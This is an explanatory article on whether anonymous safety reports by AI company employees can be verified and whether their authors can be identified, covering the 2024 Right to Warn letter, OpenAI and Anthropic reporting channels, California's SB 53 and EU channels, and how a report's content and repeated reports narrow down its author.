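# Anonymous safety reporting by AI researchers: can it be verified, and can the author be identified?

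## What is a verifiably anonymous report, and why did AI researchers ask for one?

Anonymous safety reporting lets people who work at an AI developer warn of a danger without giving their names. The warning may go to the company's board, a regulator or an outside body of experts, and it may concern something legal, such as a safety test that the company cut short before releasing a model. Whistleblowing schemes in finance and government have long taken anonymous tips. In 2024 a group of AI researchers went further and asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process.

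### The Right to Warn letter

The phrase comes from an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names and six signed as "Anonymous", including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

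The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Under the second, a company would "facilitate a verifiably anonymous process" through which its staff, past and present, could take worries about risk to the board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Under the other three, it would end agreements that forbid criticism of the company, support a culture of open criticism, and protect employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

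That last protection depends on the anonymous process. The signatories accepted that once an adequate process exists, employees should try it before going public; until then, employees should keep their freedom to speak. A company that passed off a weak channel as adequate could therefore keep its employees quiet without building an adequate one. Most of the public argument missed this link. In a reply that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #8*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form but thought that the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential material whenever they judged it right. thezvi shared some of that worry and considered the request for an anonymous process uncontroversial. The request is more open to dispute if the quality of the process decides when an employee may go to the press.

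The signatories gave three reasons for asking. Confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were unregulated. Some also feared retaliation.

The fear had recent causes. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI that spring. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a support group for AI insiders, he expected the refusal to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million. After press reports, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, said he received a formal warning from human resources after sending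 the board a memo about weak security under his own name, and was later dismissed, for which OpenAI's stated reason was a leak. This is only his account, but colleagues who heard it would understandably want a way to report to the board anonymously.

Rough figures from other industries suggest the same thing. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range reflects missing information), and only 13% had reported anonymously. Neither number is strong evidence about whether anonymity works, because these lists favour people whose names became known, as Beri and Baker point out. Someone who reported anonymously and stayed hidden would rarely appear on one.

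### What the signatories had in mind

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. The hotline had been open for about two months. Anthropic also had an anonymous hotline, for concerns about compliance with its own safety policy. If an anonymous hotline were enough, two of the leading companies had already met much of the request.

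In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the letter after three years at OpenAI, explained why a hotline might fall short. He wrote that the principles should let people deal with concerns without having to trust the company to handle them on its own. In his good example, a concern at an invented firm, AICorp, goes anonymously and simultaneously to every board member, to an official at a regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission, and to a technically trained official at a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power. In his bad example, a whistleblower phone line goes to a single director, who can tell who is calling and can keep an embarrassing concern quiet.

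Simultaneous delivery solves only one of the two problems that director poses. If five people receive a report, none of them can suppress it alone. But all five have read it, and some know the company's teams well enough to guess who wrote it. A board often includes the chief executive, whereas an outside official who has never met the team has less information to guess from. Saunders also wanted the independent organisation to be able to announce that it had received several concerns about an issue without giving the details, which would put pressure on a company while revealing less of any one report.

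The letter does not define "verifiably". Saunders came closest when he wrote that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company is broadly respecting the four principles. He called them "principles, not laws" and expected others to work out the details. Jacob Hilton, a fellow signatory, similarly complained that the public has no good way to tell whether a company is keeping its safety commitments. Together, these remarks suggest that a report is verifiably anonymous if someone other than the channel's operator can check that it is anonymous, and nobody has to rely on the operator's promise alone.

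### Confidential, pseudonymous and anonymous

Companies often use "confidential" and "anonymous" interchangeably. The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and promises not to tell others, while the recipient of an anonymous report never learns the name. *Whistleblower protection in the digital age* (Berendt and Schiffner, 2022) observes that the name of someone who reports confidentially therefore exists somewhere, even if only in an ombudsman's memory.

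Many systems sold as anonymous are only partly anonymous. A web form may not ask for a name but still record the sender's network address and the time of the message. Together, these pieces of metadata (data about a message rather than its content) usually single out one user. A case number that lets a reporter come back and answer questions is a pseudonym, which hides the reporter's name but links all of their messages to each other.

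Computer scientists use stricter definitions. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) defines anonymity as not being identifiable within a set of people, called the anonymity set. For a safety report, the set is everyone who could have written it, given what a particular observer knows. The same report can therefore have an anonymity set of 500 people for a regulator and four for the head of the team. Since observers do not normally forget, the set can shrink as they learn more but cannot grow back.

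A large set also doesn't help someone who already stands out. If a company opens its hotline to 2,000 employees, the researcher who argued against the launch in last week's meeting is still the most likely author. Pfitzmann and Hansen make the general point that adding more people to the set does not help "likely suspects".

A related property is unlinkability, which means that an observer cannot tell whether two messages came from the same person. Without it, an observer could combine clues from separate reports to identify the author. For example, one report might fit a dozen employees and a later one another dozen, with only one person in both groups.

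Pfitzmann and Hansen's definitions assume that the observer learns nothing about the sender from the message itself. This assumption suits network engineering but not safety reporting, because a report about a model evaluation is full of information about its sender. Berendt and Schiffner call this problem "epistemic non-anonymisability". If only a few people could know what the report contains, hiding the network address will not hide the author.

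### Four claims, and who can check them

An operator who calls a channel anonymous may mean any of four things, listed from weakest to strongest. The other columns show what each party could check.

| Claim | The reporter | An auditor | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient will not tell | Nothing in advance; may learn of a breach afterwards | Who can open the case file, and who has opened it | Whether a written promise exists |
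| The employer does not hold the name | Very little, since the reporter cannot see what reaches the employer | Whether test reports leave traces of their sender in the employer's records | The vendor's terms, where published |
| No single party holds the name | Their own software and connection | Whether the running system matches the published code | The design and the code |
| Nobody can infer the name | Their own estimate of who else knew | Parts of the claim, such as how a regulator picks audit targets | Mathematical proofs about those parts |

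No inspection today can show whether a recipient will keep a promise not to reveal who made a report. The recipient may keep the secret for years and then give it up under a court order. Outsiders can confirm little beyond the fact that the promise exists. Microsoft, for instance, offers employees who report concerns "the option for anonymity", but the phrase does not specify from whom they would be anonymous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cited the sentence containing that phrase when it scored the company 75% for its speak-up culture, so it was scoring Microsoft's statement without measuring anonymity.

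A company can support the claim that it does not hold a reporter's name by hiring a hotline vendor, an outside firm that takes reports and passes them on. An outside operator is also less likely to recognise a caller's voice, for example. But the vendor may now hold the name, or data that leads to it, and an audit of the employer's records would not reveal this. Berendt and Schiffner found that most commercial providers advertise anonymous reporting with follow-up messages without explaining how their systems achieve it. Some may only switch off the logging of network addresses and issue a case token, which would leave a reporter exposed to fairly simple interception.

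A reporter can rely more on a system's design, and less on trust in its operator, to ensure that no single party holds their name. The usual example is Tor, a free network that passes a message through three relay computers under layers of encryption. Each relay has only the addresses of the computers immediately before and after it. Two open-source submission systems, GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop, run on Tor. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, AIWI takes questions from AI insiders through an open-source tool that they open in the Tor browser. Anyone with the skill can read the code of these tools. Some trust is still needed, because an observer who watches both ends of the route can match messages by their timing. Berendt and Schiffner are therefore slightly generous in saying that Tor protects the sender unless all three relays collude.

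No operator can honestly promise for every report that nobody can infer the author's name, though this is the assurance a frightened employee most wants. Whether a reader can infer the name depends on what the report contains and what that reader already knows. Transparency International's *Anonymous whistleblower reports support civil courage* also cautions that anonymity is hard to maintain when only a few people know the information.

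Parts of the claim can be proved. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an employee who reports to an independent auditor through a perfectly confidential channel. Soon afterwards, the auditor investigates the employer. The employer never sees the report, but if few people had the relevant information, it can guess from the investigation who reported. Richter and Kusner consider the problem especially acute at AI developers, because their employees often see risks before any outsider can.

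They propose choosing audit targets partly at random, so that an audit might have happened without any report. They measure the protection by δ, the most that one report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. They prove that watching the audits can improve an employer's chance of correctly guessing whether a given report exists by at most δ/2. If δ is 0.1, an employer that started at even odds would be right at most 55% of the time. The protection weakens as a person files more reports, and for someone who files five, that limit rises to 75%.

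Anyone can check the proof, but checking whether the auditor follows the procedure requires access to the auditor's systems. The theorem also assumes that the auditor keeps the reports secret and that the employer learns only which targets the auditor chose. It doesn't cover an employer that reads the report or searches its own computer logs.

### Who might be looking

A reporting channel can hide a researcher's identity from one observer but not from another. Suppose a researcher on a team of six calls an outside hotline from a personal phone and reports that the team skipped half of a planned biosecurity test. The hotline vendor then sends the company a written summary without the caller's number.

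The researcher's manager has no call records but hardly needs them to work out who wrote the report, because the manager knows who planned the test, who was in the room when the team shortened it and who objected.

The company's security team, whose job is to stop theft and leaks, may have records of which accounts opened the test plan that week. Berendt and Schiffner consider this kind of surveillance difficult or impossible for a reporting system to overcome, because it is part of the employer's general infrastructure and also serves other purposes.

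The vendor, by contrast, may have the caller's number and perhaps a recording, but it has never met the six people and could not use the summary to tell them apart.

A litigant, meaning a party to a lawsuit, starts with none of this but can ask a court to order record holders to produce their records. A government agency may have similar powers and may be able to use them on the vendor, the phone company and the employer together. The agency may also be the regulator that the researcher wanted to reach, in which case it is both the recipient of the report and an observer.

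Each protection therefore works against only some of these observers. If the researcher used a Tor-based system instead of the hotline, the vendor would have no phone number to keep and a litigant would have none to demand, but the manager would still have a shortlist of six names. Leaving the date of the meeting out of the report might make the manager less certain, but it would not hide the phone number. Observers can also combine their information. Comparing the manager's six names with the security team's list of accounts may leave only one.

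Most reports will probably go to the employer, which is also the hardest observer to hide from. In *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, the organisers of a later campaign quote the letter's request for a verifiably anonymous process and expect employees to raise most risks internally first. An internal report reaches the people who know the author's team, work and opinions best, and the company has to understand the concern in some detail before it can act.

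## What do AI developers and the law now provide?

At the end of 2024, OpenAI was the only large AI developer that had published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to accept anonymous reports from their staff who work on risk, and the European Union's AI regulator now runs an online form for whistleblowers. Developers can credibly claim, at most, that they do not hold the name of someone who reports through these channels, and employees have to take even that largely on trust.

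### OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) says it started its Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports at any hour, in April 2024. In the accompanying policy, published that October, OpenAI (2024) promised to keep concerns confidential "to the extent possible" and prohibited staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used the line anonymously. An employee could not check whether colleagues obeyed this rule.

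In the 12 January 2026 revision of its policy, OpenAI (2026) tells anonymous reporters that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". The revision drops the earlier ban on seeking out a reporter's identity, though an employee handbook may still contain it, and the policy still prohibits retaliation. The new assurance covers only what the hotline's software passes to the company, whereas the ban also applied to a manager who worked out who wrote a report from its contents.

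The metadata sentence amounts to a claim that the employer does not hold the reporter's name. It does not cover what the hotline vendor holds, and the policy includes no audit result or technical description that would let others confirm the claim. OpenAI comes closer to addressing the problem of inference in an appendix for the EU, which has no equivalent for employees in San Francisco. In the appendix, OpenAI undertakes not to share with anyone beyond authorised staff information from which someone could deduce the reporter's identity "directly or indirectly", unless the reporter consents or the law requires it.

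How much the undertaking helps depends on who the authorised staff are. For suspected misconduct, the lead investigators may come from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security, the team that may also hold the file-access records. For an "AI Safety Concern", the Compliance team reviews the report with subject matter experts. It may then pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it can consult internal AI experts under safeguards, including shielding case details where necessary. However, an expert on a narrow kind of model evaluation probably knows everyone else who works on it, and so might recognise who wrote the report.

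In a preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines, under which OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It did not mention that the policy doesn't ban attempts to find out who made a report. OpenAI sets out the deadlines only under misconduct. For a safety concern, it promises only to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review has ended, and says this review is not a formal investigation.

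AIWI still found no appeal route, no published performance figures and no clear account of how independent Compliance is from executives. It advises insiders to see a lawyer before they take a serious concern to any company's internal channel, citing a finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure is hard to interpret because most whistleblowers report internally first, and an employer can hardly retaliate against someone who went quietly to a regulator and was never identified.

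### Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the December 2025 text, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot unmask the identity of any reporter". This probably means that the outside reporting platform does not give Anthropic the reporter's name, which would make the promise equivalent to OpenAI's. Taken literally, it would also mean that Anthropic cannot infer who wrote a report from its contents, which no company can promise.

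Reports go through NAVEX, a commercial hotline vendor, to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) described the system. A report about that officer goes to the company's president instead, so in both cases a senior insider is the first to read it.

On a transparency page that it updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic still described the anonymous channel as being "specifically for reporting potential violations" of its RSP commitments. But Anthropic complies with California's law through a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and that law requires large developers to take anonymous reports about breaches of the law, including a failure to follow the company's own framework. An employee who believed that Anthropic had broken the framework but not the RSP could not tell from the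 public description whether they could use the anonymous channel. Anthropic may well cover such reports in the unpublished policies that, according to AIWI, handle other kinds of misconduct.

Anthropic has promised more checks than OpenAI has. It pledged to verify compliance with the policy through monitoring and "both internal and external reviews", and AIWI calls it the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its own whistleblowing system. An external reviewer could make the anonymity claim verifiable by testing the channel and publishing the result. AIWI had no details of what Anthropic would measure or how.

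### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

In January 2026 AIWI listed Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as companies that had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. A month earlier, it had noted that some had released fragments. Google DeepMind, however, told the Future of Life Institute that its policy was public, pointing to Google's code of conduct and also mentioning "several internal policies". xAI answered that its policy was not public.

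The best evidence of what these companies offer is therefore their own reports. Companies answering the 2025 survey picked the statement that best described their provisions on anonymity. OpenAI and Anthropic picked the strongest, which combined anonymous reporting and technical protections with confidentiality for people who give their names. Google DeepMind claimed specific technical measures. xAI said it allows anonymous reporting but specified no technical measures. The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing questions, and Meta does not appear in the table of answers.

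The question was too coarse to establish much. It listed "anonymous hotline" and "encrypted system" as examples of the same level of protection, although the two can leave very different records with a vendor. None of the options covered who holds identifying data or whether an outsider had checked the protection.

The Future of Life Institute's own scores have a similar weakness, because four companies got full marks for anonymity that no independent body had certified. The institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta 10 points each for "fully anonymous reporting with secure two-way communication", and xAI 5, but it gave all eight companies that it graded 0 for independent certification of their whistleblowing systems. It also gave Anthropic no points for outside operation of its reporting channel, though AIWI later reported that the company used the vendor NAVEX. The institute may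 have graded Anthropic before its policy came out, or it may distinguish between using a vendor's software and having the vendor run the whole service.

Unpublished policies also create a risk for employees who want to read them, whereas anyone can read OpenAI's published policy at home. *AI Companies*, the web page of AIWI's campaign for publication, reports that many of the insiders the group interviewed did not know or understand their employer's system. One person it surveyed felt uncomfortable asking about it. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn that an employee had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. This is one person's account of an unnamed company, but if it is right, an employee there could attract suspicion just by finding out how the channel works.

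### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, was signed in September 2025 and requires "large frontier developers" to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that have annual revenue above $500 million. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so it isn't obvious which ones meet the test. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, identifies OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer as of 26 January 2026. Anthropic treats itself as subject to the law.

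A large developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. An employee may use it to report in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also take one of a few listed forms, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

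The researcher whose team skipped half of a biosecurity test might struggle to show a danger on that scale. It could be easier to show that the company had promised the full test in its published safety framework, which it is legally required to follow.

The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and its response. The law therefore in effect calls for two-way anonymous messaging, because a drop box that only receives messages would probably not be enough. AIWI noted that OpenAI's revised policy does not commit to these monthly updates, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

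The company must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the reporter accuses. LawAI considers this an important safeguard because it shows the board what employees are worried about and how the channel is working. But top executives could also recognise the author from a report, and the law doesn't require anyone to remove identifying details first.

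Only a "covered employee" has a statutory right to the channel. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines the term as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks a court could read this broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only the part of a safety team that works on catastrophic risk. The definition generally excludes contractors, and Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls it "quite narrow".

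The definition affects anonymity as well as eligibility. If a company admits only covered employees to the channel, the author of any report must belong to that group, which could be a few dozen people. The company may have a list of them, because it can meet its duty to inform covered employees of their rights by sending each one a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. LawAI expects companies to be able to identify internal reporters, particularly where they restrict access in this way, and points out that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

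AIWI interprets OpenAI's policy as opening the anonymous channel to all staff, and it urges other companies to do the same. An open channel is better than a restricted one, but it may help little with technical reports, whose contents already suggest that someone on the risk staff wrote them.

If the company identifies an employee, they have to rely on the law against retaliation, in which LawAI found a gap. Employees can use the anonymous channel if they report in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" what they reported. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and have no claim under SB 53. An anonymous reporter who sues would probably also have to show that the employer had guessed who they were. California's general whistleblower law helps somewhat, because it also forbids retaliation against a person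 whom the employer believes to have reported a breach of the law. This should protect a colleague whom the employer wrongly suspects.

The penalties are modest. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million cover failures such as not reporting a serious incident, but not failure to provide an anonymous channel. LawAI puts the maximum government fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. A successful lawsuit could cost the company more.

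A covered employee can also report to a hotline run by California's Attorney General. LawAI notes that SB 53 adds no requirement that such reports be anonymous or confidential. The statute does exempt them from public records requests, and from 2027 the Attorney General's yearly summary of them must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. But the Attorney General may forward the reports themselves to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state bodies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, a list that does not include the reporter's identity.

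### Europe and the US Congress

The EU relies on its general whistleblower law. Kodama and Chen (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies from the evaluation group METR, that from August 2026 employees with contracts under EU law would have enforceable protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Many researchers at American developers have no such contract.

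OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Meta did not sign. Signatories have also agreed to maintain channels for concerns, tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Kodama and Chen's summary of the code mentions no requirement that these channels be anonymous.

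The European AI Office, which supervises these developers, takes reports through an online tool. The tool and OpenAI's hotline both have "integrityline" in their web addresses, so they probably run on the same vendor's software. An employee who uses the tool from a personal device keeps the report out of the employer's systems but depends on the AI Office and its vendor for protection.

Congress has not passed a law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Six senators, three from each party, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which tracks the bill, still showed that referral as the latest action on 5 June 2026. Under the bill, employees could warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win back their job and double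 their lost pay. The bill's stated purpose is to prohibit employment discrimination against AI whistleblowers, so it would mainly help people whose employer had already identified them.

### Who receives the reports

The table compares each channel with the three recipients named in the Right to Warn letter (the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation) and shows how strong the channel's anonymity claim is.

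| Channel | Claim about anonymity | Which of the three it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | The employer does not hold the name | The board, if Compliance escalates the report |
| Anthropic's RSP channel | The employer does not hold the name | None directly; an executive reads the report first |
| Google DeepMind | Probably that the employer does not hold the name; self-reported | Probably the board, for complaints about executives |
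| xAI | At most that the recipient will not tell | None directly; xAI listed legal and HR staff and managers as internal recipients |
| Meta | Probably that the employer does not hold the name, judging by the Future of Life Institute's score | Unclear |
| SB 53 internal process | "Anonymously", which the law does not define | The board, every quarter |
| California Attorney General's hotline | SB 53 requires none | A state authority |
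| EU AI Office's tool | Rests on the AI Office and its vendor | A regulator |

None of these channels delivers a report to all three at once, which is what Saunders had proposed. An employee who wants both the board and a regulator to know has to report twice, and someone might link the two reports.

Neither AI developers nor the law provides the independent organisation. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full marks for protecting staff who report to specialist bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but permission to contact such a body does not create a channel that delivers reports to it. The outside authorities that OpenAI names in its 2026 policy are government bodies that enforce the law or have legal authority to receive reports. Outside legally protected disclosures, OpenAI still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, so a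 researcher who wanted a private expert group to judge a safety test might have to leave out the details the experts would need.

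## How can the content of a technical concern identify its author?

The facts in a report may point to the few people who knew them. This problem, called epistemic non-anonymisability, is perhaps the largest threat to a whistleblower's anonymity, according to Berendt and Schiffner.

The content of a report can point to its source in two common ways. If the report describes misconduct that people discussed at a meeting, the accused often knows who attended. If only certain employees have access to a process, or understand it, the information must have come from one of them. Even if the author heard the story second-hand, the details can then expose the person who told them. Software cannot undo this once the report has been sent.

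In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, sent The Intercept a secret document about Russian hacking. *One piece of the puzzle* (Schiffner and Berendt, 2022) asks whether the submission system SecureDrop could have protected her. Investigators started with six people who had had access to the document, and only Winner had contacted The Intercept from her work computer. SecureDrop would have hidden that contact, but the investigators would still have had six suspects and other clues.

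Reporting forms can make an author easier to identify. In *Blowing the Whistle in the Digital Age*, Marcum and Young (2019) point out that many systems ask for the time, the place and the people involved, and that each answer shrinks the pool of possible authors. They would replace these questions with a single blank box, so that reporters could decide how much to reveal.

### A chemical spill, told three ways

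Removing names from a report protects its author's identity less than one might expect. Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024) show why in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* with an invented employee, Jane Doe, who is one of five people in a company's Colours and Lacquer group. Doe sees a manager, John Smith, pour a toxin into a sink, and the paper presents three versions of her anonymous report.

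The first version gives Smith's name, the date (24 January 2023), the chemical and the room number. These are direct identifiers, or "lexical" ones in the paper's vocabulary. Although the report contains nothing explicit about Doe, a reader who looks up Smith's group can guess that the author is probably one of its five members, unless people from other groups often work there too. If Smith knows that only Doe saw him, he can identify Doe without looking anything up.

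In the second version, Smith becomes "the head of the Colours and Lacquer Group" and the date becomes the fourth Tuesday of January. These are descriptive identifiers, which anyone with the staff records and a calendar can turn back into a name and a date. The report also places the spill after "our group meeting". The word "our" is an indexical identifier, meaning that its reference depends on the speaker, and here it shows that the author is one of the group's five members. If only Doe stayed behind after the meeting, Doe must be the author. This version therefore exposes Doe more than the version that names Smith, even though it names nobody.

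In the third version, somebody pours a liquid into something, somewhere in the company, on some date. Any employee could have written this, but neither the company nor a court would act on it.

Ideally, Doe would work out the size of her anonymity set before sending anything, but Staufer and colleagues think this is often impossible because she cannot know everything a reader might compare with her text. They add that even a set of five people may not protect her, since the company could fire the whole department.

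### An invented example: the dropped test run

In this fictional example, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, an AI developer has 3,000 staff. One of them reports anonymously that the evaluation team dropped a failed run from a model's safety results, and mentions what people said at "our review meeting". The company can narrow down the author as follows.

| What the company infers about the author | People who fit |
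|---|---|
| Works for the company | 3,000 |
| Can see the model's evaluation results | 40 |
| Knows that the team dropped a failed run | 6 |
| Attended the review meeting | 4 |

Without other evidence, the company would give each of the four a 25% chance of being the author. But one of them had objected to dropping the run. If the company therefore considers the objector seven times as likely to be the author as each of the others, the objector's probability rises to 70% and each of the others' falls to 10%.

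There are still four suspects, but the objector is much less well hidden than that number suggests. The effective set size adjusts for this. It starts from the entropy of the probabilities, which measures the observer's uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that person i wrote the report. The effective set size is 2 to the power of H. Four equally likely suspects give an entropy of 2 bits and an effective size of 4, while certainty about one person gives 0 bits and an effective size of 1. In the example:

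H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × (0.1 × 3.322) ≈ 1.36 bits

Since 2^1.36 is about 2.6, the company is roughly as uncertain as if it had two or three equally likely suspects.

The result depends on the factor of seven, which in a real case would be a manager's guess. The effective size would be 3.8 if the objector were only twice as likely as each colleague to be the author, and 1.7 if the objector were twenty times as likely.

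The effective size can also make the objector look safer from identification than they are. A random guess among 2.6 equally likely suspects would be right about 39% of the time, but a company that picks the objector would be right 70% of the time if its suspicions are well founded. The 70% figure is probably more relevant to an employee deciding whether to report.

The effective size is more useful for comparing how much different clues help identify the author. Mentioning the meeting cuts the effective size from 6 to 4, and the objection cuts it from 4 to 2.6, about the same proportion. The author can leave the meeting out of the report but cannot take back the objection. Without the meeting, there would be six suspects again, but at the same seven-to-one ratio, 58% of the suspicion would still fall on the objector.

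The plain count of four has some value in a formal dispute. Wolinsky, Syta and Ford (2013), in *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks*, distinguish between the number of people who could have sent a message and the probability that each of them did. They suggest that a large number of possible senders might help a defendant create doubt in court, but accept that this defence is weak where people are not presumed innocent. It is also weak against a manager choosing whom to promote, who doesn't need proof.

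### When the same person reports twice

An observer who can link two reports can look for people who fit both, which computer scientists call an intersection attack.

Wolinsky and colleagues give the example of Alice, who blogs under a pseudonym about corruption in her city government. She always connects through Tor and never gives personal details. A corrupt official works out from the content that the blogger is local and calls a friend at the city's only internet provider. The friend notes when each post appeared and looks up which customers were online at the time. Thousands may have been online for any one post, but every other customer will eventually be offline when a new one appears, so after enough posts only Alice is left.

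Knowledge can narrow a set in the same way. Suppose the author of the report about the dropped run writes again under the same case number to say that the company omitted a known weakness in the model's safeguards from a public document. Nine people knew about the weakness. If only the objector and one colleague were also at the review meeting, the set falls from four to two. At the same seven-to-one ratio, the objector now attracts 87.5% of the suspicion, and the effective size is about 1.5. If the two people on both lists were instead colleagues who had said nothing at the meeting, the second report would rule out the objector, and each colleague would attract 50% of the suspicion.

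Even without a shared case number, a reader can link two reports if one mentions the other or both contain the same unusual phrase. Software may also be able to match their writing style. In two-way anonymous messaging, each answer to an investigator's question may contain another fact that only some of the possible authors knew.

Silence can also help identify an author. Wolinsky and colleagues consider two equally likely suspects, A and B, and an occasion when no message appears, although A could have sent one and B could not. If an author who was able to send a message would have stayed silent with probability p, the odds that the author is A rather than B are multiplied by p. With p at one half, three such occasions would leave A with an 11% chance of being the author and B with 89%. An anonymous mailbox that goes quiet whenever one member of a team is on leave could therefore identify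 that person.

Their system, Buddies, can stop a user from posting at a revealing moment, so that the user stays hidden among others who were online at the same times. It assumes that users do not identify themselves in what they write, so it cannot help when the reported facts point to the author. Close colleagues can provide similar cover in that case. If two researchers attend the same meetings and read the same files, the facts in reports about their shared work will not show which of them is the author, however many reports there are. A second report about the same project may therefore reveal little more about its author, but a report about a different project could reveal much more, especially if few people have worked on both.

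### Why expense fraud is easier to report anonymously

Suppose a sales manager claims expenses for a client dinner that never took place. The assistant who filed the claim, the accounts clerk or the client might notice. None of them needs special training to see what is wrong.

Tips about fraud come from a wide range of people. Penn State's *Whistleblower Anonymity and Protection*, a course page that uses older data on workplace fraud, reports that employees provided almost half of the tips that led to detection. Another 14.6% came from anonymous sources, some of whom may also have been employees. A company that receives an anonymous tip about a false invoice often cannot assume that the author works there.

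Far fewer people could have written a report about a dropped evaluation run, because only someone who understands the test is likely to see why one missing run matters. The team running the test may have only six people, and the developer may have good reason to restrict access to the results, for example because they show how far a model can help with a biological weapon. Marcum and Young observe that technical jargon can make a report more credible but also point to the author's job.

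Berendt and Schiffner stress that some of this follows from management choices, such as holding very small meetings and restricting access to files. In their slides, they suggest "k-anonymous access control", which presumably means that at least k people could open any given file. They present it as a fictitious example and acknowledge that it would reduce security somewhat. That loss could easily be too great for the details of a dangerous biological test. It is harder to see why a developer would need to withhold the list of excluded runs from the 40 people who can already see the results.

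Safety researchers may also have made their views known long before they report anything. Marcum and Young cite a 2013 survey of US workers in which 92% of whistleblowers had reported to someone inside their organisation and 82% had told their supervisor at some point. They conclude that most whistleblowers were probably never anonymous. The survey was not about AI, but it suggests the objector in the invented example is a fairly typical whistleblower.

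ASIC's *Attachment to CP 321* (2019), a draft guide from Australia's corporate regulator, would have companies warn reporters that people may guess who made a report if the author had talked about making one, was among the few with access to the information, or had learned it in confidence. A member of the evaluation team could easily meet all three conditions.

Working for a large company does not necessarily make an author harder to identify. The Parliament of Australia cited research in which 92.5% of large organisations accepted anonymous concerns, compared with 60.7% of small ones, and quoted the explanation that anonymity is "more feasible" in large organisations. This makes sense for a concern that any employee might have, but someone who reports a fact known to only six of the invented developer's 3,000 staff has little anonymity.

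### Suspecting the wrong person

If the company's 70% estimate is accurate, the objector is not the author in three cases out of ten. In those cases, a manager who acts on the best guess will punish the wrong person, who has no obvious way to prove that they did not write the report.

The real author may be someone who said nothing at the meeting. That person attracts only 10% of the suspicion, compared with 25% if nobody had objected. Employees who notice that speaking up shifts suspicion onto the objector may stop objecting in meetings, where the company could have dealt with the problem before anyone reported it to a hotline.

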